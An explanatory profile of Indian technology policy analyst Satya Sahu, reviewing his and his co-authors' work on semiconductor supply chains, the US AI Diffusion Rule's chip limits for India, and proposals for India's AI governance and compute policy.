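# Satya Sahu on semiconductors, US export controls and India's AI policy

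## Who is Satya Sahu, and what has he written?

Satya Shoova Sahu is an Indian technology policy analyst who writes on semiconductors, on the computing power that AI needs, and on how governments should regulate AI. He did most of his public work at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru (Bangalore), and has since joined The Asia Group, an advisory firm, in New Delhi. Much of his writing asks what India should do in an industry where other countries hold the key parts: how many advanced AI chips Washington will let it buy, what its government should do about AI and the hardware underneath, and which piece of the chip business a latecomer can realistically enter. (Shatakratu Sahu, who worked on AI and platform regulation at Carnegie India, is a different person.)

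### Career

Sahu earned a degree in arts and law at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore, then a graduate certificate in technology policy at Takshashila. By June 2023 he was a research analyst in Takshashila's High-Tech Geopolitics programme. He also returned to teach modules on semiconductors, AI governance and "responsible strategy" in the certificate course, according to *Satya Shoova Sahu*, his Takshashila Institution staff profile. His last large project there, going by his new employer's list, was the Indian half of a study of how Australia and India could work together on semiconductor supply chains, funded by an Australia-India Maitri grant.

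He is now an Associate at The Asia Group in New Delhi, where he supports the firm's South Asia practice. The firm's profile, *Satya Sahu*, gives no starting date. The Takshashila profile that mentions his teaching still describes him in the present tense, but a second Takshashila profile says he "was" a research analyst and had that wording by 28 December 2025. His latest known Takshashila bylines date from January 2025, so he most likely left between those dates. He may have left earlier, since a byline does not prove that someone is still on the staff. The web page of a November 2024 paper also says "was", although somebody may have edited it later.

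### Takshashila and Technopolitik

The newsletter directory Sidestack lists Takshashila as "an independent centre of research and education in public policy". It runs courses as well as publishing research. Sahu's former team there studies the geopolitics of technology "from an Indian national interest perspective", according to Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme*. In practice, this means judging an American rule on chip exports by its effect on India. Whether the rule slows China or makes AI safer matters mainly for what it shows about American motives.

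While many governments were paying to bring the whole chip supply chain home, the Takshashila Institution argued on *Siliconpolitik*, the page of its semiconductor project, that India should "play a different game" and build on its strength in chip design. Sahu was one of three people on the project's team, with Pranay Kotasthane, who chairs the High-Tech Geopolitics programme, and the engineer and investor Sanjay Palsamudram. Sahu later argues along similar lines, and it is hard to tell how much of the argument began with him.

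He also curated Technopolitik, the programme's newsletter on technology and international relations. It has running series on chips, space and Chinese technology, another that ties news to academic literature, and special editions on Indian budgets, US tariffs and the India-US joint statement of 2024. Individual pieces carry their own bylines, so his role as curator does not mean he wrote them. For example, Kotasthane alone wrote the August 2024 analysis of India's semiconductor budget.

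Some pieces in Technopolitik are Sahu's, including one on AI and misinformation that appeared under his name in the April 2023 podcast edition. He had given ChatGPT a hasty prompt and saw that one of the resulting passages could easily spread on WhatsApp with a doctored picture of a scientist holding up a processor. In January 2025, he and Ashwin Prasad Rao (who also signs as Ashwin Prasad) wrote two pieces on the AI Diffusion Rule, a new US regulation that sorted countries into three groups for access to AI chips. The piece on the rule's repeal a few months later is by four of his colleagues, including Prasad. Takshashila Institution's *Blogs* also lists "A Silicon Curtain", an essay on US chip controls by Prasad and Amit Kumar. Both have written with Sahu, so it is easy to credit the essay to him by mistake.

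### The published work

Sahu has written ten Takshashila Institution papers, one alone and the rest with co-authors. Nine appear in *Research*, the institution's list of publications, and the tenth is a trade paper from June 2023.

His past-tense profile lists three works by author, without titles. One is the trade paper he wrote with Miheer Karandikar, then an economics student in Pune. *Analysing India’s Position on the Information Technology Agreement* (Sahu and Karandikar, 2023) is about a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The agreement dates from 1996 and removes tariffs on computers, chips and telecoms equipment. India joined in 1997 but has charged duty on some of the goods it promised to exempt, and in April 2023 a WTO panel ruled against it. India argues that membership hurt its own manufacturers and made it dependent on imports, above all from China.

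Sahu and Karandikar instead blame India for opening its market without the industrial and investment policy that would have drawn factories in. They draw on the Lerner symmetry theorem, a result in trade theory that a tariff on imports works like a tax on exports. A phone maker that pays more for foreign parts must either charge more abroad and lose customers, or keep its price and earn less. They also point to Vietnam, which exported no electronics in 1990, joined the agreement in 2007, and was the world's eighth-largest electronics exporter by 2019. They want India to honour its commitments, study the wider 2015 version of the agreement and negotiate more free trade deals.

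The paper's theory is stronger than its comparison of countries. Sahu and Karandikar chose countries partly because they already had a large share of the electronics trade, so the cases cannot show how often low tariffs fail. India has been a member for a quarter of a century and has a weak hardware industry, so membership was not enough in at least one country. Sahu and Karandikar partly concede this when they attribute India's weakness to a lack of industrial policy.

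The second untitled entry, by Sahu and five others, is a set of conference papers from March 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (Sahu, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2024) contains four studies. Sahu wrote only the first, with Shrikrishna Upadhyaya. It compares India's patchwork of AI policies and guidelines with the rules of the United States, Britain, the European Union and China. His colleagues wrote the other three, on jobs, global governance and AI in public administration.

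The third is on defence. Sahu and Madhavan (2024), in *A Survey of Military AI Technologies*, sorted military uses of AI by function (automation, prediction, analytics) and by how much control a human keeps. They found armed forces already using AI in vehicles, targeting, logistics and battlefield medicine, but thought both the technology and the military systems around it would have to change before AI transformed much. Takshashila published the survey in December 2024, and military AI has advanced a lot since.

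The paper he wrote alone is *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, May 2024). A hardware backdoor is a hidden entry point that someone builds into a chip to spy on or sabotage the machine that contains it. Sahu calls the risk grave but reports a "striking lack" of publicly confirmed cases. He suggests that good backdoors are very hard to find, that they can pass for honest mistakes, that the hardware industry dislikes disclosing flaws, and that the benefit to an attacker may not justify the risk. If the last reason is the main one, few cases are confirmed because few exist, and the danger is smaller than the paper's opening suggests. Sahu does not settle whether backdoors are rare or mostly go undetected or undisclosed.

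Two more papers, on AI chips and on older kinds of chip, come up below. The remaining four are:

- *A Pathway to AI Governance*, with Bharath Reddy, Nitin Pai, Rijesh Panicker and Sridhar Krishna
- a working paper on the technological and economic effects of the Israel-Hamas war, with Aditya Ramanathan, Kotasthane and Sarthak Pradhan
- *Tensions Between Social Media and Democracy*, with Bharat Sharma and Sachin Kalbag, apparently from mid-2024
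- *The Geopolitics of Indian Talent*, with Vanshika Saraf, Adya Madhavan, Panicker and Arindam Goswami, apparently also from mid-2024

Sahu has also written blog posts, including one with Kotasthane on making chip manufacturing processes open-source and one with Panicker on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. He has hosted at least one podcast, in which, according to Takshashila Dispatch, he questioned G S Madhusudan, head of the Indian firm InCore Semiconductors, about what designing a chip involves.

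Sahu's body of work is small, and most of it dates from a period of about two years. It is also very collaborative, so a view attributed to Sahu is nearly always the view of two to five people.

### Chips, compute and export controls

His arguments about AI centre on one kind of hardware, the GPU, or graphics processing unit. GPUs were first made for drawing images, but they also suit AI because they do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. "Compute" usually means the total computing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes from thousands of these chips working together in data centres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the release price of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2022, at $34,000. Large projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

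In *A Primer on AI Chips*, Prasad and Sahu (2024) worried about reliance on Nvidia, an American company, for both AI chips and software. By the end of 2025, Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide. It also owns the software that programmers use to run AI on its GPUs, so a country that builds its "sovereign" AI on them depends on Nvidia for both hardware and software. Prasad and Sahu wanted policymakers to support alternatives to both.

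No country makes these chips alone. Sahu divides the work into three stages, done largely in different places: design, fabrication and packaging. American companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon do most of the design, though Huawei designs chips in China. Fabrication means printing the circuits onto silicon in a factory called a fab, and TSMC does this for nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest features, and on fast memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In packaging, workers test the finished chips and seal them into usable parts. TSMC does the final assembly of AI chips itself, but Malaysia and Vietnam have built large industries testing and packaging ordinary chips.

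India's strength in semiconductors is chip design. *Assessing India’s Readiness to Assume a Greater Role in Global Semiconductor Value Chains* (2024), from the American think tank ITIF, puts India's share of the world's chip design talent at 20 percent. This figure counts people, many of whom can work for foreign firms, so it does not measure Indian companies' share of the world's chip designs. India was only starting in manufacturing, and its first notable success was a Micron packaging plant in Gujarat.

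Because so few firms control each stage, a government with authority over one of them can cut off a customer far down the chain. It can do this through export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. China has also used them. In 2023, it required exporters to obtain special licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in microchips, and to file papers naming the end users of synthetic graphite, a battery material (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

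US export controls on computing technology for China first covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies. In October 2022 the US extended them to advanced AI chips in general, and in October 2023 it tightened the rules. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Several allies also restrict chipmaking machines. Huawei lost access to TSMC and now makes its AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain.

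Sahu and Amit Kumar doubted that this method could be extended much further. Their *USA's Options to Counter China's Increasing Dominance in Legacy Chips* (2024) concerns the older, cheaper chips used in cars, power grids and medical equipment. China had about 30% of the world's capacity to make them, behind Taiwan's 49%, and its share was forecast to reach 39% by 2027. Export controls work only when the target has to import something, and Chinese chipmakers already knew how to make these chips without much foreign help. Tariffs would raise costs for Western carmakers and electronics firms. Making the chips in the United States would not be economical either, since manufacturing costs there are 30 to 45% higher than elsewhere. Sahu and Kumar concluded that Washington should help India make the chips instead. They pointed to Indian subsidies of up to half a project's cost, wages about a third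 of Malaysia's, and a coastline well away from the South China Sea.

The paper's case against controls is stronger than its case for India. It remarks in passing that even the controls on advanced chips leak, and that has held up. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total compute. Leaky controls can still hurt China, though. Huawei made only about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. The case for India is weaker because, by the paper's own account, older chips earn thin margins and favor whoever ships the most, and an Indian fab would face the same Chinese competitors as an American one. The authors ask Washington to give tax credits to firms that buy Indian-made chips, which suggests they did not expect those chips to win on price at first.

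In all of this, India could benefit from American policy towards China. But the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited India's own purchases of AI chips, and Sahu and Prasad set out to calculate how large that limit was.

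## How many AI chips could India have bought under the US AI Diffusion Rule?

The number of AI chips India could have bought under the AI Diffusion Rule depended on whether New Delhi reached an agreement with Washington. Without one, Indian buyers could have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s under licence through the end of 2027, plus smaller lots that needed no licence. With one, each Indian company that Washington approved could have acquired the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s. Sahu and Ashwin Prasad Rao worked most of this out within three weeks of the rule's publication, and their main figures match its text. The limits never applied because the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

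### Three groups of countries

The US Commerce Department issued the rule a week before President Biden left office. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere, with exceptions that depended mainly on the buyer's country. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy almost without limit. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal. India was in a middle group with everyone else.

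The bureau, which runs US export controls, wanted the largest clusters for training AI to stay in countries it trusted. It worried about theft and resale, since Chinese companies had already bought controlled chips through subsidiaries abroad. It therefore set limits that would keep approved companies in the middle group about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

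The rule set its limits in total processing performance (TPP) rather than in numbers of chips. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,825. Dividing the company limits by 15,825 gives exactly 100,000, 270,000 and 320,000, which suggests that officials chose round numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP.

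### The four routes

In India, the rule became associated with a limit of 50,000 GPUs. Outlook Business, for example, reported that this was the country's annual limit. Sahu and Rao wrote a first explainer for Technopolitik on 16 January, then replied to this claim on 31 January in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025). They said the figure applied to only one of four routes for buying chips.

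The route that allowed the most chips was National Validated End User (NVEU) status, which a company could get by passing a US security review. Sahu and Rao give its limits as 100,000 H100-equivalents by 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027, which are the rule's year-end figures. The limit rose every quarter and would have been 60,000 when companies first had to comply. Each limit applied to one company in one country, and several companies could hold the status in India at once. Sahu and Rao blur the difference between company and country limits when they warn that powerful chips could use up "India's TPP allocation" faster. Each NVEU had its own allocation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that its chips did not count against the country's.

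Companies without that status could apply for ordinary licences, and the 50,000 figure comes from the limit on these. The US would review applications with a presumption of approval until India reached 790 million TPP, then refuse the rest. The law firm Perkins Coie converts this to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) agrees that a country could get up to double by giving the US security commitments. Sahu and Rao were right that the cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027, so the version in Outlook Business overstated it threefold. Sahu and Rao describe it as a cap on shipments, but strictly it limited how much India could hold, since chips that broke or left the country stopped counting.

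The third route was an exemption for small orders, which let each company import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Sahu and Rao say this was for work such as scientific research and drug discovery. Buyers were fairly free to use the chips as they wished, apart from uses that US export law already forbids. Tom's Hardware notes that these chips did not count towards the national cap. Ten Indian companies buying the maximum for three years would have added 51,000 H100s, which is more than the cap.

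The last option was the general validated end-user scheme, which dates from 2007 and lets approved buyers import many kinds of controlled goods. Sahu and Rao doubted that it still mattered after India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, and wrote that the new rule did not explicitly address it. But the rule restates the scheme and names China and India as the eligible destinations. It is much less clear how the scheme would have worked alongside the new caps, so they had reason not to rely on it.

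The table gives each limit in TPP and in two kinds of chip. The B200 is a newer Nvidia chip.

| Route | Limit (million TPP) | H100s | B200s (approx.) | Who the limit applied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVEU, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 44,000 | each company |
| NVEU, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 119,000 | each company |
| NVEU, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 141,000 | each company |
| Licences, 2025–27 | 790 | 50,000 | 22,000 | all of India |
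| Licences, with an agreement | 1,580 | 100,000 | 44,000 | all of India |
| Small-order exemption, per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 | each company |

Sahu and Rao were writing about Indian buyers, so they left out American cloud companies. A company from the top group could apply for "universal" status and then build data centres in India that didn't count towards the national cap. It could place at most 7% of its total AI computing power in any one middle-group country and at most 25% outside the top group. A company that owned a million H100-equivalents could have put up to 70,000 in India. Indian firms could have rented that capacity or used data centres abroad.

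The claim about 50,000 chips was accurate in one case, where India had no agreement with the US and its companies bought large quantities under ordinary licences. It was wrong as a limit on how many chips the whole country could buy.

### Newer chips

Because the rule set limits by performance, the number of chips a buyer could have would fall as chips improved. Sahu and Rao put the B200's TPP at about 2.2 times that of an H100 and conclude that an NVEU could have 43,500 B200s in 2025 instead of 100,000 H100s. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since dividing 100,000 by 2.2 gives about 45,500, while a limit of 43,500 implies a ratio of 2.3.

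The chip research firm SemiAnalysis puts the B200 at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes it worth about 2.28 H100s. The limit would then be about 44,000 B200s, so the essay's answer is more accurate than the ratio it states. At the same ratio, the national cap of 50,000 H100s would be about 22,000 B200s.

Sahu and Rao thought this would force India to choose between using the best hardware and making its quota last. I would put it more weakly, because 22,000 B200s do about as much computing as 50,000 H100s, so a buyer who chose B200s would not lose any performance. The main problem is that the cap is fixed while AI developers elsewhere use more computing power every year. The essay also says that India's government lacked the capacity to track all this in real time, but most of that work would have fallen to exporters, approved companies and the bureau in Washington.

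### Comparisons with other clusters

Sahu and Rao compare these limits with some well-known clusters, but this part of the essay is less reliable. They call xAI's Colossus, which has 100,000 H100s, the largest public AI cluster in the world. By that measure, the 2027 limit would let an Indian company build a cluster three times the size of the largest. Two sentences later, they say Meta's Llama 3 training cluster has 350,000 H100s, which would make it larger than Colossus. Meta had announced that it wanted 350,000 H100s across the whole company by the end of 2024, and it trained Llama 3 on clusters of about 24,000. The essay also overstates the combined speed of the 350,000 chips by a factor of a thousand.

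They also repeat a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 50,000 H100-equivalents to train its R1 model. That number was an outside estimate of all the advanced chips DeepSeek had access to. The company said it trained V3, the model R1 is built on, on 2,048 chips.

The corrections for Meta and DeepSeek help Sahu and Rao's case, since an Indian company could have trained a model of that class well within the limits. The Colossus comparison makes the rule look more lenient than it was, because it measures a limit for 2027 against a machine from 2024.

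The essay leaves out a restriction that could have mattered more than the number of chips. An approved company needed the bureau's permission to train a closed model in India with 10^26 operations or more, unless the model was no better than the best openly available one. Perkins Coie put that threshold at about double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time. 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would reach it in about a month, so an Indian company with enough chips to train a frontier model could still have needed American permission to do it.

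### What approval would have required

Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that the US government would let one company have 320,000 H100-equivalents without assurances from the Indian government. The rule supports them more strongly than they realised. One passage says only that such assurances "may be sought", but another makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of NVEU status, which the US could revoke if either government ended the arrangement. India therefore could not have bought the largest quantities in the essay until its government made such an arrangement with the US.

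Approved companies would also have had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standard security levels for cloud services. Large American cloud companies meet it routinely, but Sahu and Rao expected it to strain smaller Indian data centre operators. The physical requirements included server rooms without windows and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Companies would have had to give the bureau lists of their customers and report on their chips twice a year.

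They would also have had to stop depending on certain Chinese equipment. Sahu and Rao feared this would complicate Indian partnerships in other industries. The ban was fairly narrow, covering advanced chips, advanced networking gear and equipment that US regulators had already listed as a security risk. But a company also had to disclose its joint ventures with Chinese firms and most Chinese investment in it, which could have deterred some partners.

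Their last worry was that a company that built its data centres to American requirements, with American chips and software, would find it expensive to switch later to a rival such as Huawei. The rule's reward for siding with the US would therefore also make it harder for countries to change sides.

Even so, Sahu and Rao advised India to cooperate. In the short term, the government should seek NVEU status for strategic AI projects, help Indian firms pay for compliance, and negotiate assurances through the Quad (the grouping of India, the US, Japan and Australia) and iCET, a US-India technology initiative. In the long term, it should explore open hardware, such as chips based on RISC-V. Sahu and Rao accept that every data centre built under the short-term plan makes the move to open hardware harder, because the plan gets India chips soon.

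### Would the cap have mattered?

A January 2025 column in Business Standard argued that Indian firms had little to fear from the rule, because they could still rent servers abroad and the exemption for 1,700 chips a year would cover most of them. At the column's price of $25,000 per H100, the exemption would let each company buy more than $42 million of chips a year.

Sahu's former colleague Pranay Kotasthane also saw little problem with the quantities, writing with three colleagues in May 2025 that the caps were far above Indian demand and that India could have had all the chips it wanted for the next few years. He objected instead that the Diffusion Rule used export controls to protect American leadership, security, sales and foreign policy all at once. He argued that this broke Tinbergen's rule, a principle that each policy tool should serve one goal.

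In April 2025, however, the Carnegie Endowment reported that an executive at an American chip firm expected India to exceed the 50,000 cap soon. The executive said companies wanted the newest chips to run AI agents and other large services, and that the limit for those chips would be roughly 17,000. That figure implies a chip equivalent to nearly three H100s, somewhat more powerful than a B200. The executive also warned that the 7% limit, which was separate from the national cap, could hold back American cloud companies' plans in India. Chip sellers have an interest in looser rules, but the prediction about demand was reasonable.

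When Sahu and Rao wrote, the Indian government's AI programme was aiming for 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs. By February 2026 it had secured roughly 38,000, according to Business Today (2026). If each counted as one H100 and had arrived after the count began, they would have used about three-quarters of the basic cap with almost two years left, before counting private purchases. The real share is uncertain because the programme uses several kinds of chip and some may already have been in India. But the basic cap would probably have limited India's purchases before the end of 2027, and India would have needed the agreement that Sahu and Rao advised it to seek.

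### The repeal and US policy since

On 13 May 2025 the bureau began to rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. It promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's update to its *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The administration said it was rescinding the rule because it would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

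Sahu's colleagues welcomed the decision. In *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, which Kotasthane co-wrote, Reddy, Panicker and colleagues (2025) argued that India would have lost talent and investment under the rule, even though it could still have bought enough chips. Multinationals run large technology offices in India, and once the country reached its cap, these might have had to seek authorisation for chips or go without. This worry makes more sense as a point about uncertainty than as a prediction of shortages, which would conflict with the claim that the caps were far above demand. A company choosing where to build would prefer a country with no cap to one with a cap far above current demand. They concluded that Indian firms could now buy freely and that the government should reconsider buying GPUs itself.

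Prasad, Reddy and Panicker predicted in *Fathoming America’s plan to manage AI proliferation*, an article for The Hindu, that controls would persist in other forms. On the day of the repeal, the bureau also warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips and against letting Chinese firms train models on American chips. Members of Congress had proposed a Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to report their location.

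Since then Washington has relied more on deals and less on fixed quotas. The Carnegie Endowment had described this option in May 2025, with chip exports as leverage in wider negotiations, but it preferred to keep the country groups and treat India better. In January 2026 the US allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, as CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes. The next month Business Today presented an interim US-India trade deal as protection for India's access to GPUs. India also joined Pax Silica that month, two months after the group had started without it. Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Membership brings India closer to the countries that make the hardware, but it does not guarantee a supply of chips.

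The US has also begun to promote exports that the old rule would have rationed. From April to June 2026, the Commerce Department invited proposals for its American AI Exports Program, according to a Federal Register notice (2026). Groups of companies can propose packages of American AI technology for particular countries and ask for government loans or guarantees. At the same time, Tom's Hardware reported that the department was working on new export rules that would require advance authorisation for purchases of more than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department denied that the new rules would bring back the Biden rule.

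The quotas and NVEU status ended with the rule, so Sahu and Rao's most specific advice, to get strategic projects approved as NVEUs, no longer applies. TRUST also replaced iCET within weeks of their essay. Their point about counting performance would matter again if a new rule set limits by chip. Their political argument has lasted best, because India's access to the best chips still depends on its relations with Washington, and an Indian company that accepts a subsidised American package will find it just as hard to switch suppliers as an NVEU would have.

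## What did he and his co-authors want from India's AI policy?

Sahu and four Takshashila colleagues wanted India to keep the AI industry competitive, fund open-source work, regulate uses of AI according to their risk, and own a modest amount of computing power instead of trying to match the largest companies. They published these proposals in November 2023 and revised them in June 2024, after a roundtable with outside experts. The Indian government has since assembled nearly four times as many GPUs as it first planned, and by 2026 Indian analysts were arguing over whether GPUs were the right use of the money.

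### The national interest

In *A Pathway to AI Governance*, Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2024) ask how a country should govern the AI industry so that its own people benefit. They also accept the concerns about ethics and safety, which were the focus of most work on AI governance at the time. They judge policies by five values: human flourishing, democracy, a stable global order, competition and environmental sustainability. Their "national interest" is therefore much broader than an advantage over China or independence from the United States.

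They want India to adopt AI widely, partly because the Indian state is overstretched. They draw on Vijay Kelkar and Ajay Shah, who argue that governments struggle most with tasks like taxation, which combine huge numbers of transactions with official discretion, high stakes and some secrecy. AI could handle the volume and leave officials less discretion, which would give them fewer chances to extract bribes. In the first version, Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2023) also suggested that AI could simulate the results of policies and mediate between competing groups, but they dropped both ideas from the revision.

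The paper divides AI production into four stages. Developers use data and compute to build models, which run applications. Sahu and his co-authors worry most that a company that controls several stages can shut out its rivals. Google, for example, has its own chips, data, cloud service, models and applications.

### Data

Large technology companies collect personal data in return for free services, then keep it where competitors can't use it. To remedy this, Sahu and his co-authors propose a marketplace in which individuals own their data and decide who may use it. They would model it on India's Account Aggregator framework, which lets people consent to banks, insurers and other firms sharing their financial records.

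The revised paper concedes that the design behind this framework suits using finished AI models on a person's data, not training models, and that companies could carry on with their existing data practices. These limits weaken the remedy considerably, because the large companies' advantage comes from training on data that nobody else has. The marketplace would probably help a small lender or health app more than a small AI developer.

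More practically, they want the government to open up datasets that taxpayers have already paid for, including the archives of the state broadcasters, which could improve AI tools in Indian languages. A new body of data scientists and security experts would set standards and audit government departments. People at the roundtable pointed out that somebody would have to clean the data, train the staff and agree on formats. They also said AI for health relies on American and British datasets that may not fit Indian patients. The revision limits the new body to non-personal and anonymised data.

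### Compute

Indian AI companies rent most of their computing power from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which also sell models and applications and so compete with their customers. These providers can charge high fees for moving data out of their systems, which makes leaving expensive. A foreign government could also force them to hand over Indian data.

Even so, Reddy and colleagues recommend light regulation and an industry-led body to write codes of conduct. They want the government to use the size of the Indian market to negotiate with foreign providers over tax, liability and the location of data, and to support domestic providers with subsidies and public contracts. They also warn about early leaders capturing their regulators, which makes the industry-led body an odd choice, since the biggest cloud companies would probably have the most influence over it.

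In the summary of the 2023 version, Reddy and colleagues call for domestic capacity in both cloud infrastructure and AI chips. The 2024 summary leaves out the chips and ties the case for cloud capacity to national security. The main text changed less, and in both versions it asks for state-backed GPU clusters to serve companies, universities, the army and the government.

The revision adds a section on the "compute conundrum". *India's Compute Conundrum* (Mohanty and Ranjan 2024) had used the phrase four months earlier, and Amlan Mohanty took part in the Takshashila roundtable. A government can build as much computing capacity as possible in pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), or it can use a smaller amount well for particular jobs in farming, health and education. Sahu and his colleagues chose the second for the time being,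 because smaller models trained on relevant data would be enough for those jobs. They would reconsider if general intelligence promised a clear geopolitical advantage. They admitted that India had no reliable measure of its existing compute and no good estimate of future demand, which made it hard to put a number on the "modest" capacity they favoured.

Buying GPUs would not make India independent either. Nvidia's licence terms forbid the translation software that lets programs written for its chips run on competitors' chips. Sahu and his co-authors suggest that India's many chip engineers could help create a software layer that gets around this dependence, but they leave the details to further study.

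They were more hopeful about Open Cloud Compute, a project the non-profit initiative People+AI launched in May 2024 with 24 partners. It would let small data centres across India sell computing power through a single marketplace. They feared that whoever ran the marketplace would become a monopolist, and pointed to the body behind UPI, India's instant payment system, which limits how many transactions outside apps may handle. Small, scattered data centres would also be better at running models than at training large ones, because training a large model takes thousands of chips with very fast connections between them.

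According to Takshashila's summary, Transitions Research's *Why AI Governance Must Contend With Semiconductor Geopolitics* argues that AI depends on chips from training to deployment, so any serious attempt to govern it must deal with the politics of semiconductors. The AI Diffusion Rule supports this, since Washington tried to use chip exports to control where companies could train advanced models. The summary doesn't name an author. Sahu works on similar topics, but so do several of his colleagues, and the article should not be credited to him without better evidence.

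### Models and applications

Because a handful of companies were well ahead in general-purpose models, the paper proposes a market with every kind of model from closed to fully open, and regular government grants for important open-source projects, whether Indian or foreign. In 2023 the authors wrote that the benefits of such grants would greatly outweigh the costs. By 2024 they said only that the benefits "could" justify the spending. The roundtable suggested that the money would be well spent on open models for people who need a service, such as oral cancer screening, but can't pay for it.

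Sahu and his co-authors say that fully open models let researchers reproduce results without depending on a company's decisions, but are harder to protect against misuse. They also say that Meta and Google give away some of their AI tools because owning the platform that everyone else builds on is profitable.

Talent is a harder problem. The paper cites estimates that India has 16% of the world's AI talent but that more than 80% of its top researchers move abroad. India spent 0.64% of its GDP on research and development, while China spent 2.4%. Sahu and his co-authors want more research funding and new centres of excellence, but think India's engineers give it a better chance in applications than in frontier models.

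This fits their doubts about ever-larger models, which they thought might run short of good data or cost too much for most users. They accepted that if performance kept improving with scale, a few large companies would build the models that everyone used. General-purpose models have improved enormously since 2024, and India now faces that outcome. Small models can still do narrow jobs well, but the case for relying on them is weaker than it was then.

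The paper recommends a risk-based approach to applications, similar to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Developers would take more care where mistakes are serious and have more freedom elsewhere. Sahu and his co-authors expect competition at the earlier stages to solve most other problems. This is the least developed part of their programme, because they do not specify which uses would count as high-stakes or who would enforce the rules.

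### The risks of AI

Reddy and colleagues worry about biased decisions on jobs and credit, disinformation, state surveillance, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They dismiss talk of human extinction as hype and accuse Sam Altman and Elon Musk of spreading it. They also reject the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, saying it exaggerated hypothetical dangers and ignored real ones.

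More than 1,000 researchers, technologists and public figures supported the letter, and commercial self-interest can't explain all of that support. The paper does not address their reasons, though it is reasonable to be suspicious when a leading company asks the government to license its competitors.

Safety and the national interest have also become harder to separate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model was so good at hacking that in April 2026 the company limited it to about forty organisations, none of them Indian. In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari (2026) argues that India might have earned early access if it had already built safety institutes and ways to test such models. If Bhandari is right, a country that wants advanced AI for its economy has a selfish reason to invest in safety.

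The Indian government's priorities have nevertheless ended up close to the paper's. It hosted the global AI summit in February 2026 and made access and practical use the main themes. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to AI safety in the first summit's 2023 declaration and none in Delhi's.

### The IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, between the two versions of the paper. Bhandari gives its budget as ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.1 billion at 2026 exchange rates. Around ₹4,568 crore of that, or 44%, was for compute.

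India first aimed for 10,000 GPUs and had about 38,000 by late 2025. At the February 2026 summit, it announced a new target of 100,000 by the end of the year, according to Singh and colleagues.

The compute budget is about ₹1.2 million ($13,000) for each of the 38,000 GPUs, roughly half the price of an H100 in early 2025. The Mission can support that many GPUs on this budget because it subsidises access to them and uses several kinds of chip. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would cost about ₹12,000 crore, more than the Mission's entire original budget.

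India's total is still modest in the paper's sense. It has well under half as many GPUs as xAI's Colossus cluster, and they are of mixed types and have to serve many users. The programme also resembles the public supercomputer that the paper describes as an interim measure, on which start-ups would rent time. Sahu and his co-authors worried that such a machine would fall behind as faster chips came out, and India will face the same problem every few years.

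### Should India own its compute?

The best reason for India to own compute is that foreign suppliers can cut it off. Chips already in Indian data centres would keep working if Washington tightened its export rules, which matters most for the army and essential government services. NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit* goes further and treats domestic compute and chip manufacturing as necessary for India's success. The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule hasn't removed the risk. Bhandari reports that the US Government Accountability Office considers the repeal a rule in its own right, which has to go to Congress before it can formally take effect.

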